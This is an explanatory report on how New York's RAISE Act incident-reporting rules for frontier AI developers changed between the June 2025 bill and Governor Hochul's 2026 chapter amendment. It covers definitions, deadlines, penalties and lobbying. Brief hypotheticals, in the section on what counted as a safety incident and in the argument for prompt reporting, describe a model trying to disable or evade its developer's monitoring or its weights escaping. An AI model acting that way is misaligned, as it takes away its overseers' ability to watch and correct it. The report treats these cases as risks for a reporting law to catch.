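# How New York's RAISE Act Rules on Reporting AI Safety Incidents Changed, from the 2025 Bill to Governor Hochul's Chapter Amendments

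## What is the RAISE Act, and why does it exist in two versions?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to publish safety information about those models and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act forms Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

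State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The Legislature passed the first version, S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace it. The replacement, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, became law on 27 March 2026. This report calls the first version the June 2025 bill and the second the amended law. Both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but they differ on which events count as incidents, who must report them, which agency receives the reports and the maximum penalty for failing to report.

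The attorney general, New York's chief law officer, can sue developers for civil penalties under both versions of the act. Under the amended version, an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, will receive incident reports.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

The act covers only "frontier models", a term for the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The amended law, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and is adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

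An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips, running nonstop at full speed, would take just under four months. Few companies can pay for computing on that scale. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a June 2025 article by a firm that tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers in question. The number of models above the threshold is likely to grow, though. The law firm Baker Botts, writing about California's statute, which sets the same threshold, cited a projection of around 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if current trends hold.

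Computing power is a proxy for capability. A developer can count operations before anyone knows what a new model can do, so it can tell early whether the law applies to it. But computing power doesn't always reflect capability. In knowledge distillation, for example, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and the smaller model may need far less computing.

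The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the June 2025 bill, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Other models had to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and their final training run had to cost more than $100 million at average published US cloud prices. The amended law has neither cost clause, but its count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A distilled model therefore comes under the amended law only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Both texts apply only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York.

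### Why the state wants prompt reports

The Legislature gave its reasons in ten findings in section 1 of S8828. The list opens with New York's lead in AI innovation and research and the benefits AI could bring. The seventh finding is a concern that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks unless their makers take careful precautions. The amended law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

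The Legislature also found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide information that is consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. It found that incident reports help the government track the effects of AI systems after release and notice if a dangerous capability appears in a frontier model. According to the ninth finding, reports also keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

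The argument for reporting is that developers see trouble first. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), or if a model begins to evade its developer's monitoring, the evidence is in the developer's own systems, which a state agency cannot see independently. MultiState compared the arrangement with the rules that make companies notify authorities of cybersecurity breaches. The findings, which were added after the June 2025 bill, are a statement of purpose and cite no particular incident or study.

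### How New York passed the act and then rewrote it

New York bills usually start as matching pairs, one in each chamber. Bores's Assembly bill dates from 5 March 2025, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, and Gounardes's Senate bill followed on 27 March. When a sponsor amends a bill, the Legislature adds a letter to its number, A for the first amendment and B for the second, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. S6953-B is the second amended version of the Senate bill, dated 9 June 2025. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June, and the Assembly substituted it for its own A6453-B and passed it the same day.

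New York's constitution gives a governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if the Legislature has gone out of session. If the governor does not act within the 30 days, the bill is rejected, which City & State (2024) described as a pocket veto. Both periods start when the Legislature delivers the bill, not when it passes, and MultiState pointed out that the constitution sets no date for delivery. By custom, legislative leaders wait until the governor's office asks for a bill, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) also described. The governor's lawyers often take longer over controversial or legally complex bills. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December 2025, 180 days after it passed, and she signed it on 19 December, near the end of the ten-day period.

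A governor who signs a bill may attach an approval memorandum to explain the decision. The memorandum can also be used when the governor wants changes to the bill. According to *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024), a report for the news site New York Focus, the governor signs the bill, the memorandum outlines the agreed changes, and the sponsors commit the two chambers to vote on them in the next session. The RAISE Act was signed this way, with approval memorandum 76, and became Chapter 699 of the Laws of 2025 (each new statute receives a chapter number in its year).

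The changes come in a new bill, called a chapter amendment, which needs a vote in both chambers and the governor's signature like any other statute. According to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”*, a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, the new bill has its own number and usually the same sponsors, and most chapter amendments pass between January and March. The agreement behind them is informal and has no legal force, although Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which the Legislature had failed to pass the agreed changes. Until the governor signs the second bill, the first one is the law.

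Gounardes introduced S8828 on 8 January 2026. It replaces all of Article 44-B in the 2025 statute with a new article of the same number. It also moves the starting date from the ninetieth day after the statute was signed to 1 January 2027. Only the change of date took effect at once, and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The dates below come from the bill trackers PRIA (*New York S 6953*) and BillSponsor (*New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)), and from FastDemocracy's record of the Assembly bill.

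| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces S6953 in the Senate |
| 12 June 2025 | Both chambers pass S6953-B |
| 9 December 2025 | The Legislature delivers the bill to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 699 of 2025 |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the amending bill, S8828 |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
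| 25 February 2026 | The Assembly substitutes S8828 for its own A9449 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 96 of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended law takes effect |

The *2025 End of Session Report*, a summary of that year's New York legislation, gave the act's effective date as 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after 19 December 2025. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after that effective date. On paper, then, the June 2025 bill, including its duty to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, was in force for just over a week. S8828 has no clause about that interval.

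### Why a governor prefers this route to a veto

A New York governor can only approve or reject a bill as a whole, so a veto also rejects the parts that have wide support, as the legal blog post *Chapter Amendment vs Veto in New York* points out. Vetoing the RAISE Act would have left New York with no law on frontier models, and Hochul would have taken the blame. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, after heavy lobbying by technology companies. By signing the RAISE Act on agreed terms, Hochul got a law and, within a few months, most of the wording she wanted.

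Legislators have their own reasons to accept chapter amendments. They can announce that their bill has become law, and few people read the later amendment. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, a state senator who had been through several such negotiations, told Bragg and Mellins that a chapter amendment was "preferable to a veto", because sponsors can try later to regain what they lost. The possibility of a veto also influences the talks even when nobody mentions it. City & State (2021) quoted another senator, Diane Savino, as saying "Sometimes you got to swallow it" about a change she had disliked.

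The threat of a veto override matters little in practice, even when a bill has 58 votes in the 63-seat Senate, well above the two-thirds an override needs. Bragg and Mellins found that Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions without overriding a single veto. Delivering a bill to the governor late weakens the threat further, because the regular session is long over by December.

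Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins calculated in January 2024 that she had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, and had vetoed about one in eight. Some of these amendments fix drafting errors or make a law easier to run. Others remove a central provision. The LLC Transparency Act, for example, would have created a public database of who owns limited liability companies, but her office got the database removed, so that only law enforcement and regulators could see the names. Critics object above all to the secrecy, because all 213 legislators can vote on a bill in June, but the governor, the legislative leaders, the sponsors and their staffs rewrite it in private in December. Hochul has answered that the Legislature passes hundreds of bills in the last days of its session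 and leaves no time to negotiate beforehand.

The RAISE Act was one of the more heavily rewritten bills. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to SB 53, the frontier AI law California had enacted a few months earlier, and that New York's legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in, including the 72-hour deadline.

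### Summaries that mix the two texts

Accounts of the act contradict each other, and many date from the months between the two signatures. They conflict because a chapter amendment becomes public only when a legislator introduces it. For nearly three weeks after 19 December 2025, the only official text was the one Hochul had signed and agreed to replace, so lawyers and journalists had to describe the deal from press releases.

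Some coverage described the deal as if it were the signed law. Caitlin Andrews, a reporter for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the "final text approved by Hochul" covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the text Hochul signed had no revenue test. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that the final version was not yet out, but in the same sentence gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date, which was then only in the agreement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* was more careful and warned readers that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

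PRIA's page on S6953 correctly marks the bill as law, but it still lists the June 2025 terms, which included penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million and a 90-day wait before the law took effect. The amendment has replaced those terms.

A summary that mentions "safety incidents", "large developers" or a $10 million penalty is usually describing the June 2025 bill, while one that mentions "critical safety incidents", the $500 million revenue threshold or the new office in DFS is usually describing the amended law. The comparison here follows the wording of the printed bills, which settles any conflict between accounts.

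## What incident reporting did the Legislature pass in June 2025?

The June 2025 bill required large developers to disclose safety incidents affecting their frontier models to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. The division coordinates New York's response to terrorism, natural disasters and other emergencies. The requirement is a single paragraph, section 1421(4) of Senate bill S6953-B. Its practical effect would have depended on the bill's definitions of "large developer," "critical harm" and "safety incident."

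### Large developer

The bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The spending condition made no difference for most companies, because an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself. It mattered for distilled models, which qualified as frontier models at $5 million. A company that distilled one model for $10 million and trained no others was not a large developer, so it had no duty to report.

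The bill covered only nongovernmental organizations and individuals, and it exempted accredited colleges and universities for their academic research. Nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, objected to that exemption in a joint letter of 12 May, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They asked why the state would exempt any model if such models were inherently dangerous. A company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties.

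The definition applied to a company that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company in the middle of its first such training run was apparently not yet covered and would have had no duty to report the theft of its partly trained weights.

Very few companies met the definition when the Legislature voted. In *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause review of the bill, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. If he was right, xAI was the only large developer in June 2025, and the other companies MultiState had named would have become large developers as they trained bigger models.

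### Critical harm

A critical harm was one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that did $1 billion or more of damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it, in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct by an AI model that had no meaningful human intervention and that would, if a person had done it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

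The amount of damage was therefore not enough by itself to make an incident a critical harm. If a criminal gang had used a model to write malicious software and then done $2 billion of damage to hospitals, this would not have been a critical harm, because the gang controlled the attack throughout and used none of the listed kinds of weapon. If a model had planned and carried out the same attack alone, it probably would have been. Most cyberattacks would have fallen outside the definition, although Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) described the bill as making developers liable for threats such as cyberattacks.

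Harm that another person inflicted with the developer's model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

### Safety incident

Any known case of critical harm was a safety incident. The bill also listed four kinds of event that could be safety incidents before anyone came to harm:

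- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape of a frontier model's weights;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to a model;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Developers had to report an event on this list only if it happened in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Without this condition, they would have had to report constantly. For example, running a model through a borrowed account is unauthorized use, and AI agents often take small steps that their users did not ask for. These events usually don't affect the risk of a mass-casualty attack, but the theft of the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons plainly does.

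Many events would have been harder to classify. For example, a model might try and fail to disable its monitoring during an internal test. One engineer might take the attempt as evidence that the model was more dangerous than the company had thought, while another might conclude that the test and the controls had worked. The bill did not define "demonstrable evidence" or specify how much the risk had to increase. It also did not limit reporting to released models, so an attempt during an internal test could have qualified.

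In its *Memorandum in Opposition S.6953A (Gounardes)/A.6453A (Bores)* (2025), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade association with more than 1,200 member companies, called the definition ambiguous and said it would make developers account for "theoretical incidents that could prove impossible to accurately track". CTA was right about the ambiguity. Its complaint about tracking is weaker, because the duty to report began only when the developer learned of an incident or of facts pointing to one, and section 1421(4) did not require a developer to follow every use of its model. Mowshowitz took the definition to cover failures in a developer's safety arrangements that made the developer more worried, and he thought companies should report them.

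### The 72-hour report

The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the safety incident or of facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The reasonable belief would usually come first, so a developer could not safely wait until its investigation was complete. The bill made no allowance for weekends, so a company that found strong signs of a theft at 6 pm on a Friday would have had until 6 pm on Monday to report it.

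The bill did not specify whose knowledge counted as the company's, though an engineer might notice a problem days before a manager heard of it. It did require each developer to write a safety and security protocol before deployment, with a plan for reducing the risk of critical harm and the names of senior staff responsible for compliance.

A report had to contain:

- the date of the safety incident;
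- the reasons why it qualified as a safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it.

The developer did not have to name the cause, estimate how many people the incident affected, describe its response or send a later update. Mowshowitz argued that two sentences would be enough. In his sample report, a company gives the date of an unauthorized access to its model and says it is now more worried about future unauthorized access. The sample is probably a little too short, because the company would also have had to connect the access with a risk of critical harm. Only events with that connection were reportable, though the explanation could have been brief.

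A separate clause barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the act, including incident reports.

*New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), by the law firm Hunton, summarized the duty in the same terms but abbreviated the state division to "DHS", which usually means the federal Department of Homeland Security. The bill gave the federal department no role.

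### The ban on deploying a dangerous model

The June 2025 bill also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined deployment as using a model or making it available to others, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Developers judged the risk themselves and did not need the state's approval before a release, but the attorney general could challenge their judgement in court.

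The ban made a safety report more consequential for the company that filed it. The company had to explain why an event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm and send that explanation to the attorney general, who could sue it for creating an unreasonable risk of the same harm. An increased risk is not always unreasonable, and a developer might repair a failed control within hours. But a company that reported the escape of a model's weights and kept the model in service would have given the attorney general a starting point for an investigation.

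The bill did not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it, which would have given a cautious lawyer a reason to read "safety incident" narrowly. But failing to report was also a violation, for which the attorney general could seek civil penalties.

### How the bill changed between March and June

The reporting duty was in the bill from the start. Bores's Assembly bill, A6453, has the same wording as the Senate bill that the New York State Senate printed on 27 March 2025. The sponsors amended the Senate bill on 3 June, producing S6953-A, and again on 9 June, producing S6953-B, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025).

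| | March 2025 | S6953-A, 3 June | S6953-B, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Known critical harm counts as a safety incident | No | No | Yes |
| Human involvement allowed in a model's criminal conduct | Limited | Limited | None that is meaningful |
| Annual audit by a third party | Yes | Yes | No |
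| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on deploying a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four kinds of event and the three required contents stayed the same in all three versions, but the recipient changed twice in a week. In the 3 June version, which the New York State Senate still publishes, the attorney general could see a report only by asking the homeland security division. The final version required each report to go to both, so the attorney general would learn of incidents without relying on the division.

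In the earlier versions, a critical harm that had occurred was a safety incident only if it also fitted one of the four kinds of event. A disaster that a customer caused with ordinary, authorized access to a model might have fitted none of them. S6953-B made critical harm a safety incident in itself. It also narrowed the definition of critical harm, by tightening the condition on human involvement and by requiring that the developer could reasonably have prevented harm that someone else inflicted. This made fewer events reportable, because the four kinds of event counted only if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

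The audits and the employee protections had given the state other ways to find out about problems. Under the March version, a large developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted material. The auditor had to assess the company's compliance with section 1421, which included the reporting duty, and list any noncompliance. The company then had to publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general. An auditor could have discovered an incident that the developer had not reported.

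Employees could also have reported a safety incident. Under the March version, a large developer and its contractors could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. This applied even if the developer was complying with the law. The protection also covered contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and corporate officers. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an order against the company.

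While the bill was pending, Bores stressed the importance of third-party audits and whistleblower protections in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In a talk less than two weeks before the vote, which the research organization FAR.AI published as *Frontier Model Safety*, he still listed the audit among the bill's main requirements and pointed out that the company would choose its own auditor. Gounardes mentioned neither provision when he announced the Senate's vote on 12 June.

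The audit had been one of the industry's main targets. In their letter of 12 May, the nine signatories called it a barrier to new companies that could not afford complex compliance. They also suggested that the bill might require state approval before a model's release, which no version did. In a 9 June memorandum on S6953-A, CTA's vice presidents argued that there were not yet enough auditors and no agreed auditing standards. The sponsors removed the audit from the bill that same day.

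The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to other parts of the bill. In its letter of 3 June, CCIA (2025) argued that developers cannot foresee what others will do with their models, especially open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. It compared the developer to an engine maker, who should not be liable if a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes. It also opposed a clause that voided contract terms shifting liability under the act to users, because open-source licences commonly contain such terms. S6953-B dropped that clause and adopted the stricter test for harm that other people inflict.

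These changes closely followed the industry's objections, although the timing alone does not prove that lobbying caused them. The sponsors also removed a requirement that developers write a safety protocol before training their first frontier model. After these changes, the state depended on developers to report incidents, apart from what employees chose to disclose under the protection of other laws.

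### The vote and the arguments for and against reporting

The bill had support from both parties. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists 17 Senate sponsors, two of them Republicans (George Borrello and Tony Palumbo), and Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors in the Assembly. All 21 Republicans who voted in the Senate supported the bill, according to Mowshowitz, and the one vote against came from a Democrat. The Assembly vote was 119 to 22, with Democrats in favor 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22.

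Some critics complained that the Legislature had rushed the bill and held no public hearing. Mowshowitz answered that the bill had been public for months and that New York bills do not usually get hearings. His answer is fair for the reporting duty, which had barely changed since March, but weaker for the version as a whole, which was three days old when both chambers passed it and lacked two provisions that Bores had been promoting.

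In a press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes wrote that companies would have to disclose incidents such as the theft of a dangerous model or a model behaving dangerously. In arguing for the bill, he noted that many companies had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to, and a company under competitive pressure could cut corners. He also cited OpenAI's finding that its newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

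The release is better evidence of a risk than of a gap in reporting. Gounardes also listed the use of American AI models for surveillance in China, scams based in Cambodia and a global cybercrime network. Developers would probably not have had to report such cases under his bill, because people ran those operations and ordinary fraud would not show an increased risk of critical harm.

The industry raised few objections to the reporting duty itself. The nine signatories did not mention it in their letter, and neither did CCIA. CTA criticized the definition of a safety incident but not the deadline. Mowshowitz responded to a claim, which he attributed to "some", that writing a report within three days would distract a company from dealing with the incident. He found it hard to believe that such a short statement could be much of a burden and noted that 72 hours was already a common deadline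 for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The required contents suggest that he was right about the writing. Most of the work would have been in deciding whether an event qualified, and a company facing a possible lawsuit might have wanted its lawyers involved in that decision while its engineers were still investigating.

Opponents also warned about the effect on startups. According to Mowshowitz, Brianna January of Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have had to do anything, and the $100 million spending condition supports him as far as direct duties go. CTA's vice presidents made a more careful argument, that many startups build their products on open models and would lose out if large developers became less willing to release them.

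### What the June 2025 bill lacked

The bill set no separate deadline for emergencies. A developer that believed people were in immediate danger had the same 72 hours to report as one that had discovered a theft of model weights with no immediate consequences. The amended law adds a 24-hour rule.

The June 2025 bill required only large developers to report incidents. It also did not require either state body to set up a channel for reports from the public. Under the amended law, the new office must create a reporting mechanism for both developers and the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

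The bill did not exempt incident reports from New York's public-records law, under which anyone can ask to see a state agency's documents, so a company reporting a security failure risked having its description made public. The records law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would still have applied. The bill let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect trade secrets, customer privacy and public safety, but it made no similar provision for incident reports.

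The bill did not, however, require the state to publish the reports or an annual summary of them, so without a records request the public might have learned nothing. It also did not say what the attorney general and the homeland security division should do after receiving a report. It set up no dedicated office, provided no money and gave neither body the power to write detailed rules that might have settled what "demonstrable evidence" meant. The agreement Hochul reached with legislators in December created an office with powers to make rules, charge developers fees and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

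## Why did Governor Hochul change the bill, and how was the new text agreed?

In her approval memorandum of 19 December 2025, Governor Hochul wrote that the June 2025 bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Technology groups had been asking her since June to veto the bill or, once California had enacted SB 53, to match that law. In December she proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording. Gounardes and Bores refused a straight copy, and in the days before her deadline they won back the 72-hour limit, the duty to report on a reasonable belief and a higher fine for repeat violations, but not the duty to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone is hurt.

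### Lobbying from June to December

On 17 June 2025, five days after the vote, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto the bill, repeating its argument that the bill would make developers liable for things outside their control. Chamber of Progress wrote to her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were still pressing her to reject it in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

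The American Innovators Network also appealed to voters. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, found that the group had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, in addition to signing New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. The Google ads appeared more than 6 million times, and some of the group's Facebook ads included a form letter to send to the governor. The larger companies had their own lobbyists, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like this one.

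Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before, and a second one in December 2024, before he introduced the bill. He said some replied in detail, while others offered no comments and later funded the campaign to kill it. He named Californian venture capital groups in particular.

The bill also had many supporters, including labour groups, startups and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Polls put support among New Yorkers at 84%. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the negotiations, found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill were in favour.

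Supporters and opponents of the bill both raised money for Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the trade association for New York's technology companies, also held fundraisers, according to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun campaigning against Bores, who was running for Congress. Its allies released the first attack ad in the same week that Hochul sent legislators her draft. Bores saw the ad as a warning to her and told Rolling Stone, "They want the governor to be intimidated" (quoted in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*).

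Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, denied that donations had any influence on government decisions. The public record neither confirms nor refutes this. Money came from both sides, and one of the people who thought the committee had scared Hochul called that view a "gut reaction". But the industry got most of what it had asked for.

### The governor's draft

The Legislature delivered the bill on 9 December, and Hochul sent back a marked-up copy the same day, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her office did not publish the copy, but reporters at City & State and Bloomberg Government saw it, and other reporters spoke to people who had reviewed it. Their accounts agree that Hochul had crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53.

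Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and Dayen gave the most detail on incident reporting. Under the draft, developers would have had 15 days to report instead of 72 hours, except when there was an imminent risk of death, and would have had to report only after harm had occurred. The maximum fine would have been $1 million for any violation. The draft also dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and the clause on distilled models, and it defined large companies by revenue over $500 million instead of spending on computing. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping the distillation clause "let China off the hook", because the sponsors had written it with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind.

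A source told Axios that the draft no longer required companies to report security incidents. This was probably an exaggeration, since Dayen described a 15-day reporting duty in the same draft. The source may have meant that companies would no longer have to report thefts and security failures until these had hurt someone.

The draft went further than New York's technology lobby had wanted, according to Lapowsky's sources, who said Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the June wording to SB 53. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky, but its president, Julie Samuels, argued publicly for alignment with California. She told City & State that if the two states had similar rules, "we've just created a national standard".

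Legislators received the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), three people with knowledge of the talks described a stalemate. They thought a veto was likely if this was Hochul's last offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a copy of California's law. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology and venture capital companies. On 15 December, The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025) publicized an appeal by parents and young people for Hochul to sign the bill as passed.

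President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, during the talks. Hochul had already sent her draft, so the order did not prompt it, although Trump had said that week that he would sign such an order.

### What the sponsors won back

In the week of the signing, Bores, Gounardes and Hochul reached a compromise that kept California's text as the base and changed some terms. The table compares the reported terms of Hochul's draft with the June 2025 bill and with the text that legislators introduced in January.

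| | June 2025 bill | Governor's draft | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reasonable belief starts the deadline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shorter deadline for imminent danger | No | Yes | Yes, 24 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only after harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
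| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New office to receive reports | No | None reported | Yes, in DFS |

The sponsors wanted to keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but Hochul proposed 15 days. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, wrote of "strong efforts" to get the longer period. The trade groups had not objected to the 72-hour deadline in their letters before the June vote, so the 15-day period seems to have entered the talks with the California text.

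Hochul's draft would have required a company to report an incident only when it had definitely taken place, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. The sponsors restored the duty to report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. That duty applies to a narrower set of events than it did in June, however, because the agreed text took its definition of an incident from California.

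Hochul wanted a flat $1 million fine, but the sponsors got $3 million for repeat violations, a tenth of the amount in the bill the Legislature had passed.

Nobody has said publicly who first proposed the DFS office. Neither the June 2025 bill nor SB 53 includes such an office, and none of the reports on Hochul's draft mentions one. The sponsors considered it an improvement on California's law, and Gounardes told City & State that it had broader authority than California's arrangement. Hochul also announced the office, and Berman and Oberfield wrote that its powers were narrower than the sponsors had hoped. Most likely, the sponsors asked for a stronger regulator and Hochul agreed to a version of it.

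The sponsors also made two changes to the wording of the rules on safety plans. According to City & State, developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in the California wording. The plans must cover how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so these changes affect incidents too.

The sponsors' largest loss on reporting concerned the theft of model weights. Gounardes considered California's rule, under which a company reports a theft only if it causes death or injury, a dangerous flaw. His communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written their own provision "to close a loophole" and thought a theft "enough of a red flag" to be reportable by itself. The June 2025 bill was not quite that strict, since a theft also had to give evidence of an increased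 risk of critical harm, but it would often have required a company to report a theft long before anyone was hurt. According to Gounardes, the sponsors failed to persuade Hochul's office, which would not depart from the California rule. He added that they would try to fix it in the future.

The California text was also stricter than the June 2025 bill in its 24-hour rule and its lower threshold for deaths and serious injuries.

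### The approval memorandum

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note, reproduces the passage of the memorandum that sets out the agreement. Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications" and listed published AI frameworks with standardized criteria, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a provision on models that others have modified, and the new office. She did not list the lower fines, the revenue threshold or the removal of the deployment ban.

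Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity had some merit, since the June 2025 text did not define "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. For most incidents, the agreed text replaced that test with death, injury or other harm, which is easier to recognize. But a lack of specificity does not explain why the fines had to fall by 90%, or why a company with little revenue should be treated differently from a rich one that trains the same model. A more specific bill could also have kept the early warning of harm, for example by listing which thefts of model weights a company had to report.

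Hochul better explained the choice of California's text in her press release of the same day, saying that the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Samuels had made much the same argument for a shared standard.

The memorandum also describes the 72-hour duty differently from the bill that followed. Hochul wrote that companies would report within 72 hours "of having made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident had occurred, and her press release gave the same starting point. In a New York State Senate press release the same day, the sponsors said that developers would have to report whenever they reasonably believed that an incident had occurred.

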